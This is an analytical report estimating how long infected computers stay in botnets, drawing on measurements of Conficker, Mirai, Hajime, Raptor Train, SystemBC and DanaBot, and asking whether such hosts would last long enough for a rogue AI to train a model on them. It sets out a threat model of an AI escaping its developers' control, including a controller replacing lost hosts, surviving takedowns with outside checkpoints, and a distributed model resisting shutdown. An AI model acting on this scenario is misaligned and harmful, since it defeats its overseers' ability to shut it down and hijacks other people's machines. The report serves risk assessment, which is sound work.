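# How long infected computers stay in a botnet, and whether that is long enough to train an AI model

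## What would a training run need from a botnet?

A botnet is a group of devices, such as office PCs, servers, home routers or security cameras, infected with malicious software that lets someone other than their owners control them. This report calls each infected device a host. The software on each host contacts the controller over the internet and carries out the commands it receives. Criminals have used botnets for more than twenty years to send spam, steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency and knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Owners often notice nothing, or only that the device has become slow.

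Orders usually reach the hosts through a command server, a machine that the hosts contact at intervals. This is convenient for the controller, but anyone who gains control of the address that the hosts contact can cut the controller off from them. Police and security companies do this in operations called takedowns. They may seize the command servers, or get a court to redirect the address to a sinkhole, a server of their own that logs every host that contacts it and sends no orders. Some botnets pass orders from host to host instead, which leaves no single server to seize, though defenders have disrupted several of those as well. A takedown doesn't have to remove the software from the hosts, where it can stay for years and keep trying to contact the controller. This happened with Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows machines from 2008 onwards.

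The worry is that a rogue AI, an AI system operating outside its developers' control, could use infected computers to train a stronger model. Training takes weeks, and infected computers keep joining and leaving the botnet. Whether they stay long enough depends first on what training requires of a machine.

### What a training run does

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. At the start of training the weights are random, so the model produces nonsense. In each training step, the training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next word, measures the errors, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the errors, and applies those changes. A large run consists of many thousands of steps.

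One machine would take far too long to do this, so developers spread the work over many machines, called workers. A common method is data parallelism. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes it as training several copies of the model at the same time, each on its own share of the data, and then synchronising them. Without synchronisation, the copies would diverge and each would be poorly trained. In synchronous training, every worker must finish a step before any can begin the next, so a single missing machine can hold up all the others. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes single runs that keep hundreds of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) synchronised for weeks.

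Workers training a model together have to exchange a lot of data. A full copy of a model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 16 gigabytes. Data centres connect their servers at 400 gigabits per second or more, as Rahman notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), and at that speed the copy takes a third of a second to send. Over a 100-megabit home connection it takes 21 minutes. If workers had to do that after every step, training over the home internet would be impractical, however long infected PCs lasted. Newer methods let each worker take many steps alone before exchanging anything, and compress what it then sends. Kryś and colleagues say these methods can reduce synchronisation by as much as a factor of 500, and they point to startups that have already trained models of about 10 billion weights on GPUs on different continents.

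Machines fail in data centres too, so training programs periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's whole state from which it can resume. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs that had to recover 103 times, about once every five hours. The median wait until the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. A run can therefore survive even if no single machine lasts to the end, as long as it has a saved checkpoint and replacement machines are available. Each replacement needs time to fetch the model and catch up before its work counts. This joining time is at least 21 minutes for the 8-billion-weight model on a home connection.

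### How long runs last

The length of a run follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Each weight costs about six operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. With N weights and D tokens, the work comes to 6ND operations, and the duration T is

T = 6ND / (W × F × u × g)

where W is the number of workers, F the peak speed of each, u the fraction of that peak which the run achieves, and g the fraction of the time that goes into steps the final model keeps. Reflection AI published all of these for Beam. The model uses 23.4 billion weights for any one token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, on chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, with u at 18% and g at 77%. The formula gives 20 days, close to the 21.9 that the run really took.

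Halving the number of infected computers doubles the training time, and so does halving their speed. A controller could in principle make up for weak machines by training for longer, but then more machines would leave the botnet during the run, and defenders would have more time to look for the command server.

| Model | Published | Days of training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 15 | Epoch AI |
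| PaLM | 2022 | 64 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 95 | Epoch AI |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 89 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 90 | Epoch AI |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 33 | Arcee AI |
| Beam | 2026 | 21.9 | Reflection AI |

Most of these durations come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It finds that the training time of the largest language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 models, each among the five largest by computing power when it came out. Training time for notable models of every kind has grown more slowly, multiplying by 1.2 each year since 2010.

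The two newest entries probably don't reverse the trend, because they come from smaller companies with very fast chips and a limited budget. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the company could afford just over 30 days on 2,048 GPUs. The leading laboratories may well train for longer, but the newest model in Epoch AI's list of durations dates from July 2025, so the list doesn't show how long their current runs take. Later phases of training also add time. After the first phase, Reflection AI spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks, using about 10,500 GPUs. A run over the public internet that anybody could join in the spring of 2026 took 40 days, according to *Agora* (2026).

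Training runs also have an economic upper limit, which Epoch AI puts at about nine months and expects the largest models to reach around 2027. A developer who starts earlier gets more computing time but is stuck with older methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a rate r, starting T years before a fixed deadline yields useful training proportional to T × e^(−rT), which is greatest at T = 1/r. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, which makes r about 1.4 and T about 8.6 months.

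A botnet's controller buys no chips, so part of this argument doesn't apply. Counting only improvements in algorithms, the same formula gives a maximum worthwhile length of about eleven months, but it doesn't estimate how long a botnet could sustain a run. Three weeks to three months is a reasonable range to compare with how long hosts stay infected, and slow hosts would push a run towards the long end of that range or beyond.

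### Where the worry comes from

Much of the writing on this subject is about machines whose owners agree to take part. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that many participants train a model together over the internet in exchange for a share in the model. The main danger, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem", is that a model spread over thousands of participants keeps running as long as enough of them stay online to hold it, whereas a company can cut the power to a data centre. If the model can influence people, it may also go on recruiting more machines. To stop it, all the participants would have to withdraw within a short time, and those who earn money from it would be reluctant to do so.

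Long works for Pluralis Research, a decentralised training company, and concludes that decentralised training would lower the overall risk from advanced AI because its methods and data would be public and no single company would own the result. Readers can doubt that conclusion and still accept Long's description of the problem. Kryś and colleagues describe it as a loss of "shutdownability", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the difficulties regulators face.

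Both papers use Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, to gauge how much computing power such a pool could hold. Kryś and colleagues count about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak in 2020, with the GPUs supplying around 94% of the computing power. They warn against applying the total to AI training, which is a very different kind of work. Long compares the project's peak of 1.2 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second) with the roughly 350 exaFLOPS of the chips that Meta alone planned to own by the end of 2024. Long thinks that payment could close this gap, as it did for Bitcoin mining, but a botnet cannot pay the owners of the computers it infects.

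Rahman considers a developer who trains secretly, in breach of the rules, by spreading the hardware over many small sites. Each site has no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common data-centre GPU) and an ordinary 100-megabit connection. In Rahman's simulation, two such sites and $1.6 million of equipment are enough for a run of 10^24 operations, a little under a third of what Beam's first phase needed. This suggests that slow connections are a much smaller obstacle than they once were. But Rahman's developer buys good chips and can keep them running for up to two years, while an infected PC lacks such chips and would not be available for that long.

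Online forum debates about rogue AI have mostly been about scale. Some people argue that gaming cards and data-centre GPUs are spread around the world and hardly anyone tracks them, and that an AI split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells would be as hard to root out as a hacker network. Others reply that governments could fairly easily block payments for computing, and that a large operation is easier to find than a small one. Even those who expect rogue AIs to be hard to shut down do not claim that they would get 5% of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. Both sides mostly picture the AI buying or renting its machines, perhaps with the proceeds of crime. An AI that can extort money may have little use for other people's laptops, which is a fair objection to the whole botnet scenario. Kryś and colleagues raise a different doubt, that large companies would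 quickly adopt any method that made scattered hardware more useful, and so keep their lead.

These arguments cover the number and speed of the machines a rogue AI could get, but not how long it could keep them when their owners want them back.

### Four durations

"How long does a botnet last?" can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ by orders of magnitude for the same botnet.

The infection lifetime is the time from a host's infection until its owner cleans, loses or replaces it. A session is a much shorter, unbroken period in which the host is switched on, connected and able to work. A laptop can stay infected for a year and never be on for more than a few hours at a time. The population as a whole can outlast any of its members if new infections keep up with losses. The period of control lasts as long as the controller can give the hosts orders, and a takedown can end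 it in an afternoon but leave every host infected.

Some invented numbers show how the four work together. Suppose a run needs 10,000 workers at every moment for 33 days. If each host is on for a third of the time, the controller needs 30,000 infected hosts to have 10,000 live ones. If the average infection lifetime is ten days, a tenth of the 30,000 disappear each day, and the controller has to replace them with 3,000 new hosts. Over the whole run, the controller needs about 129,000 machines, including the original 30,000. In general, the number of new hosts needed per day is W / (a × L), where W is the number of workers, a the fraction of time that a host is on, and L the average infection lifetime in days. No single host has to last for 33 days, as long as the population stays large enough throughout.

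Session length matters because a host that has been off overnight comes back with old weights and must download the current ones before it can contribute to training. The 21-minute joining time worked out above takes up about 4% of an eight-hour session and about 70% of a half-hour session. A host whose sessions are all shorter than 21 minutes contributes nothing, even if it stays infected for years.

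Losing control of the botnet is different because it removes all the workers at once. A checkpoint stored outside the botnet would save the progress made so far, and the controller could resume from it on other machines. But a controller who loses the botnet on day 20 of a 33-day run would need another 10,000 live hosts to continue at the same speed.

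## How do researchers measure how long a host stays infected?

Researchers estimate how long a host stays infected from the traffic it sends, because they can't watch infections from start to finish on thousands of strangers' computers. They treat the first and last messages recorded from a host as the approximate start and end of its infection. The estimate depends on which traffic they can record and how they decide that two messages came from the same host.

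### What each instrument records

Conficker's hosts generated a list of 250 new domain names every day and tried to connect to them, so the controller could reach the whole botnet by registering one of them. To build a sinkhole, defenders worked out how the hosts generated the list and took over the names. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied the sinkhole's logs in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. The logs run from February 2009 to September 2014 and cover most of the machines in the world infected with Conficker. Each entry contains little more than an internet address and a time.

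When a host stops contacting a sinkhole, researchers can't easily tell why. Its owner may have cleaned it, thrown it away, gone on holiday, or put it behind a firewall that blocks the connection. Sometimes the sinkhole itself was down, usually for a few hours but once for several weeks. Asghari and colleagues compared each week's worldwide count with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of weeks that were furthest from it, reasoning that infected machines don't vanish in large numbers and then all come back. They left out Malaysia, where the gaps lasted months, probably because of national filtering. Sinkhole logs also usually lack infection dates, so a host that appears on the first day may have been infected that morning or a year earlier.

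A network telescope is a large block of internet addresses that no device uses. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so much of the traffic they receive is scanning, including scans from infected hosts that try random addresses to find new victims. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) used a telescope of 4.7 million addresses to track Mirai, which appeared in 2016 and mainly infected cameras, video recorders and routers. Mirai's scans are easy to identify because they repeat the target's address in a field where other software puts a random number. The telescope received 116 billion of these scans in seven months.

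Telescopes are good at dating the start of an infection, since a Mirai host begins scanning almost at once. Griffioen (2022) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence* that the first scan reached a telescope of only 65,000 addresses about 15 minutes after Mirai started on a device. Telescopes can also run for years. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, by Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, uses more than four years of records on Mirai-like infections. But a telescope receives nothing from a host that doesn't scan, and many botnets spread by other means, such as infected web pages.

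Peer-to-peer botnets, in which hosts pass orders to one another, allow a third approach. A researcher runs a crawler, a program that asks one host for its list of other hosts, then asks those hosts for theirs, until it finds no new ones. Repeated crawls show which hosts have appeared or disappeared. Hosts are easy to track in some botnets. In Hajime, a botnet of home and office devices, each host gives the crawler an identifying key, although it makes a new one at every restart. Storm, an older botnet of PCs, was much harder to crawl because uninfected computers used the same network, a bug made its identifiers unreliable, and some participants deliberately filled the network with false entries.

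A crawler that has to open connections also misses hosts that can't accept them, including many PCs behind a home router or company firewall. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) found in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* that outsiders could reach only about 20% of the hosts in Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details from Windows PCs. Torpig used central command servers, so nobody could have crawled it, but the figure gives an idea of how many PCs a crawler might miss in other botnets.

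Network operators can record which addresses their customers contact and when. Analysts search these records for signs of a botnet, such as scanning or requests for the domain name of a known command server. An operator can also work out which customer held an address at a given time, which outsiders cannot do. However, the records cover only one operator's part of the internet, and analysts find only botnets that behave as they expect.

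### One host with many addresses

Apart from operators, most observers can tell hosts apart only by their internet addresses, which change. Providers assign addresses to customers from a shared pool and reassign them, daily in some networks. This can greatly distort a count of infected machines. The Conficker logs contain 223 million different addresses for 2009 and 120 million for 2013, but Asghari and colleagues estimated that just under a million machines were still infected by late 2014.

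The size of the distortion varies between countries. A Dutch subscriber can keep the same address for months, while a German one typically gets a new address every 24 hours. For February 2011, Asghari and colleagues counted the infected addresses in both countries over periods from three hours to a week. Both totals rose as the period grew, but the German total rose much more steeply. Part of the increase came from machines that had not been counted before, because people switch their computers on at different times. But nearly every infected machine had probably made contact by the sixth or seventh day, and the number of addresses per day was stable, so almost all the addresses added by then were new addresses for machines already counted. A ranking by weekly addresses would have made German providers look far worse than Dutch ones only because German providers reassign addresses more often.

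Researchers instead counted the different addresses seen in each hour and averaged the counts. Few hosts change address within an hour, so this nearly eliminates double counting. It also misses many hosts, since most Conficker machines contacted the sinkhole only about once a day. The average can still measure decline if the hourly count catches the same fraction of infected machines in 2011 and in 2013, because a 30% fall in the count then means a 30% fall in the population. But the hourly count doesn't follow individual machines. New infections replace some of the machines that are cleaned, so the population's rate of decline doesn't show how long each machine stays infected without further assumptions.

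Torpig allowed researchers to check the hourly method against a nearly true count. Stone-Gross and colleagues worked out which domain names the hosts would contact in the following weeks and registered some that the controllers hadn't. From 25 January 2009, the hosts connected to the researchers' server, until the controllers changed the software ten days later. Each host made contact every 20 minutes and sent an identifier based on its hard disk. In 2,079 cases, the same identifier arrived with conflicting details, such as a different version of Windows, so the researchers counted each distinct combination as one host. After they removed 114 hosts that appeared to belong to other researchers or curious outsiders, 182,800 remained. Over the same ten days, the server received connections from 1,247,642 IP addresses, nearly seven per host.

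| Country | Addresses | Hosts | Addresses per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 |
| United Kingdom | 21,465 | 4,792 | 4.48 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.75 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.83 |

Counting addresses makes Italy and Germany each appear to have more than twice as many infections as the United States, which actually had the most. One computer used 694 addresses in ten days. The number of hosts was 36.5% below the number of addresses over a day, but only 1.3% below it over an hour. This supports the hourly method, at least for hosts that make contact as often as Torpig's did.

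A botnet's live population can be much smaller than its total size. In a typical hour, 49,272 Torpig hosts contacted the server, about 27% of the ten-day total.

Address churn causes a different error when researchers measure lifetimes. A German PC that stays infected for 30 days and gets a new address every day looks like 30 PCs that each stayed infected for one day. A researcher who treats each address as a host mostly measures how often the provider reassigns addresses.

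Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, use the providers' habits to correct the totals. Suppose that every address in a network lasts d days and that a study lasts T days. A host that is online and infected throughout will then use, on average,

1 + T/d

addresses. The extra 1 is there because the study usually starts and ends partway through an address's life. With daily reassignment and a ten-day study, the formula gives 11 addresses per host. Torpig's German hosts averaged 13.35, so many of them must have changed address more than once a day. Dividing the number of addresses in each network by the appropriate factor gives an estimate of the number of hosts. In tests over 28 days, this was 52% more accurate than the best earlier method for Hajime and 69% more accurate for Mirai.

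Böck and colleagues found that seven of 14 earlier papers estimating botnet size had counted addresses over 24 hours, which is long enough for many hosts to be counted twice. Their own method produces only a total, so it can't be used to track individual hosts.

### Many hosts with one address

Address sharing produces the opposite error. The devices behind a home or office router usually share one public address, and some providers put many customers behind a single address. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that 9,336 Torpig hosts on private networks shared 2,753 addresses, so a count of addresses would have missed more than two thirds of them. Providers in India shared addresses so widely that Asghari and colleagues saw no way to correct for it and left the country out.

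Sharing an IP address makes infections look longer than they are. If twelve PCs in an office share one address and are infected one after another for a month each, the address appears infected for a year. An observer might conclude that a single PC was infected the whole time.

### Recognising a Mirai infection again

To measure infection lifetimes properly, researchers need an identifier that stays the same when an infected computer's address changes. Torpig provided one, but the researchers' takeover of that botnet lasted only ten days. Griffioen and Christian Doerr found another in Mirai, an unintended result of bad programming.

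When Mirai starts on a device, it randomly picks a port number and a setting called the window size, which the device then includes in every scan it sends. Each has 65,536 possible values, which makes about 4.3 billion combinations. The pair stays the same until the device restarts or someone cleans it, even if the internet provider assigns the device a new address. So if scans with a particular pair stop coming from one address and resume from another in the same network within two hours, they almost certainly come from the same infection.

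A coincidence is still possible when there are millions of infections, but a flaw in the generator helps researchers rule it out. The generator's starting state depends on when Mirai started and a few other values with a narrow range, so a researcher can try every possible starting state and work out when a given pair could have arisen. If the pair couldn't have arisen in the previous two hours, the scans from the new address must come from an older infection that has moved.

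The two-hour limit comes from the size of the telescope. A device that sends 25 scans per second has a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the telescope's 65,000 addresses within two hours. In practice, the scans that Griffioen and Doerr matched arrived an average of about seven minutes apart.

Griffioen's study recorded 24 million infections in 12,112 networks over nine months of 2018. About 4 million of those infections changed address while they lasted. Hosts that changed address did so after 33 hours on average, and about 30% of the networks that reassigned addresses did so every 24 hours. Griffioen compared these results with an earlier study that had used small test devices in people's homes, and the two agreed on the reassignment interval in nearly every network where a comparison was possible.

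Unlike with Torpig, counting addresses would have underestimated the number of Mirai infections. Address churn alone would have inflated the count by about 20%, but so many infections shared addresses that the count would have included only 55% of them. In one small network, 287 infections shared a single address. A correction factor calculated for one botnet therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

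The same problem affects the best-known figures on Mirai. Over seven months, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded scans from 55.4 million addresses, but their hourly counts never exceeded about 600,000 infected devices. Some of the difference is address churn and some is real turnover, with new devices replacing those that dropped out. Researchers can't separate the two using addresses alone, so Antonakakis and colleagues warn against using address counts to measure the botnet's size.

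Even Griffioen and Doerr's method doesn't quite measure how long a device remains available to a controller. Mirai exists only in memory, so a restart removes it. If the device is reinfected, it generates a new pair of values, and the method counts a new infection. A camera that restarts every week and is reinfected within the hour would appear in a year's data as 52 week-long infections. Its controller could use it for nearly the whole year, but would lose any unsaved work at each restart.

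### Three statistical traps

Even if researchers could identify every host without error, they could still measure very different lifetimes in the same botnet. Suppose 100 hosts become infected each day, of which 90 stay infected for one day and 10 for 91 days. If this has gone on long enough for the botnet to stop growing, it contains 90 + (10 × 91) = 1,000 infected hosts at any moment.

If 90 of 100 newly infected hosts stay infected for one day and the other ten for 91 days, the mean lifetime is (90 × 1 + 10 × 91) / 100 = 10 days. The median, which is the middle lifetime when they are sorted from shortest to longest, is one day. The mean is ten times the median because a few very long infections raise it without changing the median. If those ten hosts stayed infected for three years each, the mean would exceed 100 days and the median would still be one day.

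Now suppose the researchers list every host infected at a given moment and find out how long each infection lasts in total. Most short infections end before that moment or begin after it, so 910 of the 1,000 hosts on the list have long infections, even though only one in ten new infections is long. The mean length of the infections on the list is 83 days.

A short study instead underestimates how long hosts stay infected. Suppose researchers follow one day's 100 new infections for ten days, and ten hosts are still infected when the study ends. Recording these as ten-day infections gives a mean of 1.9 days. The researchers should record them as "at least ten days", which standard statistical methods can handle. But those methods can't recover what happened after the study ended, and in this example nearly all the infected time comes from those ten hosts.

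A sinkhole that runs for ten days has both the snapshot problem and the cut-off problem. It logs the 1,000 hosts present at the start and another 1,000 that arrive later. With 1,000 hosts infected at any moment, the total over the study is 10,000 host-days, or five days per host, which is half the true mean of ten days. The takeover of Torpig also lasted ten days.

The last column of the table shows the result of putting each figure into the earlier formula for replacements, assuming for simplicity that the hosts are always on and that the controller wants to keep 1,000 of them.

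| What the researchers calculate | Lifetime in days | New hosts needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Median of new infections | 1 | 1,000 |
| Mean of new infections, with those unfinished after ten days entered as ten | 1.9 | 526 |
| Mean time visible in a ten-day log | 5 | 200 |
| Mean of new infections, followed to the end | 10 | 100 |
| Mean of the hosts infected at one moment | 83 | 12 |

Only the full mean gives the correct figure of 100 new hosts a day. The snapshot is a better guide to how many hosts will last through a training run, because the controller starts with the hosts infected on that day, and most of those are long-lasting. After a 33-day run, 580 of the original 1,000 hosts would still be infected, compared with only 10 of 100 hosts newly infected on the first day.

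## How long do individual hosts stay infected?

Measured infections last from a few hours to more than a month, and much of the difference is due to the type of device. Many infections of home routers and cameras end within a day, while servers in data centres often stay infected for over a month. The typical lifetime on PCs is less certain, because the best recent figures come from a botnet whose users mostly stole passwords and then abandoned the machines.

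### Routers and cameras

Hosts in Hajime, the botnet whose hosts have identifying keys, had some of the shortest lifetimes, with a median of about five hours. For *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues crawled the botnet every 16 minutes from 26 January to 1 June 2018 and collected 10.5 million keys. They measured a host's lifetime as the time between the first and last sighting of its key.

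A host makes a new key when it restarts and when the controller updates Hajime's main program. To avoid counting updates as departures, Herwig and colleagues looked separately at two ten-day periods without updates. From 8 to 18 March, the median host lasted 5.6 hours, and 18.3% of hosts lasted more than a day. From 14 to 24 April, the median was 6.9 hours, and 23.7% lasted more than a day. Between the two periods, Hajime had started infecting another group of routers, which stayed longer than the earlier hosts.

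The mean must have been longer than the median. The crawler found about 84,000 new keys per day, and about 40,000 hosts were live at any moment until late March. The earlier formula for replacements therefore gives a mean of about 11 hours. The true mean was probably higher, because the live population was mostly larger after March and the updates ended many keys early.

Mirai grew very large even though its hosts didn't stay infected for long. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, according to Antonakakis and colleagues. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* gives a doubling time of 76 minutes in those early hours, which is consistent with that total. The botnet then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices and peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that it had shrunk to about 100,000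 by the end of February 2017. These totals don't show how long any one device stayed infected.

Griffioen measured how long hosts stayed infected directly in early 2018, using the identifier in Mirai's scans. Over six weeks, 7,500 honeypots (decoys that look like vulnerable devices) logged 203,920 infected hosts and showed which variant of Mirai each was running. Routers stayed infected for 12 hours on average, but the standard deviation was 89 hours.

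That is an enormous spread. If every infection had the same chance of ending in each hour, the standard deviation would equal the mean, but here it is more than seven times as large. Most of the routers must have dropped out quickly while a few stayed for a very long time. Those few make up much of the botnet at any given moment, for the reason explained in the previous section. If m is the mean lifetime and s the standard deviation, the hosts infected at one moment have an average total lifetime of

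m + s²/m

which here is 12 + 89²/12 = 672 hours, or 28 days. A controller who took over the botnet on a random day would find these infections halfway through on average, with about 14 days to go. This is only a rough estimate, because a small number of very long infections can change the standard deviation a lot. It also assumes a stable population, which Griffioen did find: an average of 27,182 devices became infected each day and 26,757 stopped being infected. The balance was fragile, though. Griffioen, in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, concludes that Mirai and its variants would die out if their controllers didn't keep giving them new pushes.

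### Why restarts end infections

A device keeps its running programs in working memory, which is wiped when the power goes off. A program can come back after a restart only if permanent storage holds a copy of it and something tells the device to start it. Mirai deletes its own file once it is running, which makes it harder to find but leaves no copy to start again.

Restarts can't be the only thing ending Hajime infections. Herwig and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and about once a month in developed ones. If only restarts ended infections, Hajime's hosts would have lasted longer in the United States than in Brazil or India, but they generally had shorter lifetimes in the United States.

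Malware may cause some of the restarts that remove it. Griffioen compared several variants in the same network and found that devices running Miori restarted after 106 minutes on average, and those running Masuta after 32 minutes. Hajime infections there lasted nine times as long as the network's average. The devices restarted at different times, so a power cut or an organised clean-up can't explain the difference. Griffioen concludes that malware often causes the restarts that remove it. Training a model would put a much heavier load on these devices than scanning does, so it may make them restart even sooner.

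Malware that exists only in memory can stay on office routers for a long time, because companies rarely switch off the big routers at the edge of their networks (Lumen, 2026). Lumen, an American telecommunications company that runs a large part of the internet's backbone, gives the example of J-magic, a hidden program on Juniper routers that waits for a special signal before it does anything. Lumen found only 36 addresses worldwide that matched J-magic's signature between March and September 2024.

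### Raptor Train and its 17 days

Raptor Train was a botnet of routers, cameras, video recorders and network storage devices, probably run by a group working for the Chinese state. Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, followed it from mid-2023, when it had more than 60,000 active hosts. The team's report, *Derailing the Raptor Train* (2024), found that hosts in a sample of about 30,000 kept contacting their command server for 17.44 days on average.

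Black Lotus Labs also gives a much longer lifetime of about 77 days (75 in the full report) for the servers the controllers used to run the botnet, most of which they had rented. This figure does not measure how long devices stayed infected.

In most cases, the controllers hadn't given the malware any way to survive a restart. Black Lotus Labs thinks they didn't need to, because there were so many vulnerable devices that they could always infect more. In August 2024 the botnet had about 30,000 hosts on average. With a mean lifetime of 17.44 days, keeping it at that size would have taken about 1,700 infections a day, including reinfections.

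Raptor Train's mean is more than 80 times Hajime's median, although both botnets infected similar devices. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median, and part probably comes from how the researchers counted hosts. Hajime's keys change with each reinfection, so a reinfected device counts as a new host. For Raptor Train, Black Lotus Labs measured how long a device kept contacting a command server. If it identified devices by their addresses, a router that was reinfected an hour after a restart would appear to have been infected the whole time.

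For a training run, Hajime's figure shows how soon a device is likely to lose unsaved work, while Raptor Train's 17 days is closer to how long a controller could keep using the device. The 17 days also fits the estimate that routers in developed countries restart about once a month, and the United States had more of Raptor Train's hosts than any other country.

### Devices rented out as proxies

Some criminals rent out infected devices as proxies. A proxy passes on a customer's traffic so that it seems to come from an ordinary home, which helps the customer get past fraud checks. Lumen tracked two such services that mainly use home routers and other small devices.

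NSOCKS had more than 35,000 hosts a day in 180 countries, and about 40% of them stayed active for a month or longer. At least 80% of its hosts came from one botnet, Ngioweb. The other service, 5socks, had about 1,000 active hosts a week. It relied on old devices whose manufacturers no longer fix security problems, and its hosts lasted just over a week on average. By the measurements above, both services kept their hosts far longer than Hajime or Mirai did, but neither figure shows whether a host was available continuously.

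Lumen also publishes yearly totals, which give a very different impression. It detected 1,482,113 addresses belonging to NSOCKS in 2025 and an average of 11,881 a day. (The daily number is lower than 35,000 probably because of a takedown of Ngioweb.) If the average covers the whole year, each address was active for only

11,881 × 365 / 1,482,113 = 2.9 days.

This is hard to reconcile with 40% of hosts lasting a month, unless many hosts changed address or the 40% refers to hosts active at one moment. The same calculation can be done for eight of the botnets and proxy networks in Lumen's lists, and for seven of them the result is between 2.7 and 4.2 days. Those seven include very different kinds of networks, so the similar results are more likely due to hosts changing address than to infections all lasting about equally long.

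### Infected servers

Hosting companies rent out virtual servers, which work like separate computers but share a physical machine. Customers run websites and other services on them, so the servers stay on day and night. They also usually keep the same address, which makes it much easier to measure how long they stay infected.

SystemBC is malware that turns computers into proxies. Black Lotus Labs' *SystemBC* describes a botnet of about 1,500 hosts a day, nearly 80% of them virtual servers from large commercial providers. During several months of observation, close to 40% of the hosts stayed infected for well over a month. Many owners seem to have neglected their machines, since the average host had 20 known, unfixed security flaws. Some probably didn't notice the infection either, even though one server sent more than 16 gigabytes of proxy traffic in a day, as much data as a full copy of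 the 8-billion-weight model from the first section.

Silent Push, a security company that began tracking the SystemBC botnet in 2025, found 10,340 infected IP addresses in one part of it, with about 2,888 active on an average day. Hosts stayed infected for 38 days on average, and some for more than 100 days. Most of the addresses belonged to hosting companies. Silent Push says this helps explain the long infections, since home IP addresses change much more often.

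The 38 days could still include gaps. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL*, a notice that passes on SystemBC records obtained by the police, warns that the malware's database stored only the first and last contact with each infected machine. A machine could have been infected several times in between. Silent Push doesn't use that database, but any measurement from first to last contact has the same problem. If an owner cleaned a server after a week and it was reinfected a month later, it would seem to have been infected throughout.

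Even so, two separate teams found that many servers stayed infected with SystemBC for more than a month. This is the best evidence that an infected machine can be available for the length of a short training run. The mean infection time reported by Silent Push is longer than either Trinity Large or Beam took to train. But the botnet was small, with 1,500 hosts a day by one count and 2,888 by the other.

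### PCs

DanaBot was malware that criminals could rent to steal information. *Inside DanaBot's infrastructure* (2025), by Black Lotus Labs and Team Cymru, studied it from late 2024 until a takedown in May 2025. Half of the victims contacted a command server on only one day, and 75% of infections lasted less than three days.

This may not be how long a PC normally stays infected. The researchers think that DanaBot's users quickly took what they wanted and then moved on to things such as installing different malware or selling their access to a ransomware group. A PC that stopped contacting DanaBot could therefore still have been under a criminal's control. The researchers also couldn't see all the victims, because just under half of the command servers received some of their traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The size of the botnet is uncertain too, since their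 summary gives about 1,000 victims a day, while the main text gives 1,000 to 3,000 a week.

As with Raptor Train, DanaBot's command servers lasted much longer than its infections. The average server was active for over a month, and about a quarter were active for over two months. Using these figures for infected PCs would overestimate how long they stay infected by a factor of ten or more.

For Mylobot, another botnet of Windows PCs, Lumen counted 1,377,437 addresses in 2025 and an average of 12,035 a day, which gives a rough estimate of 3.2 days per address. This is similar to the DanaBot figure but doesn't confirm it, because it is one of the seven results that probably reflect address changes.

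PCs can stay infected for much longer than three days, as many of Conficker's did. DanaBot's infections were short because one group of thieves wanted the PCs only briefly. A controller who wanted to use them for computing would have a reason to keep them infected longer, though heavy computing would also make the owners more likely to notice.

### Infected for months, available for hours

Even a PC that stays infected for months does no work while it is switched off. For *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones* (2006), Dagon, Zou and Lee observed dozens of botnets over six months and found that the botnets' activity rose and fell with the time of day. They suspected that people were turning their computers off at night.

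In their model, each region has a function α(t), which is the fraction of its computers that are online at time t. If I computers in the region are infected, the live population is

α(t) × I

and adding up all the regions gives the live population of the whole botnet. A botnet that is mostly in one country will therefore shrink every night and grow again in the morning, even if nobody cleans a single machine.

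If an office PC is infected for 13 weeks and is on from 9:00 to 17:30 every weekday, about 88 days pass between its first contact and its last. But it is on for only 552 hours, about a quarter of the 13 weeks, and never for more than eight and a half hours at a time. If it also sleeps for an hour at lunchtime, the controller gets 130 sessions of less than four hours each, and loses the time the PC takes to join at the start of each one.

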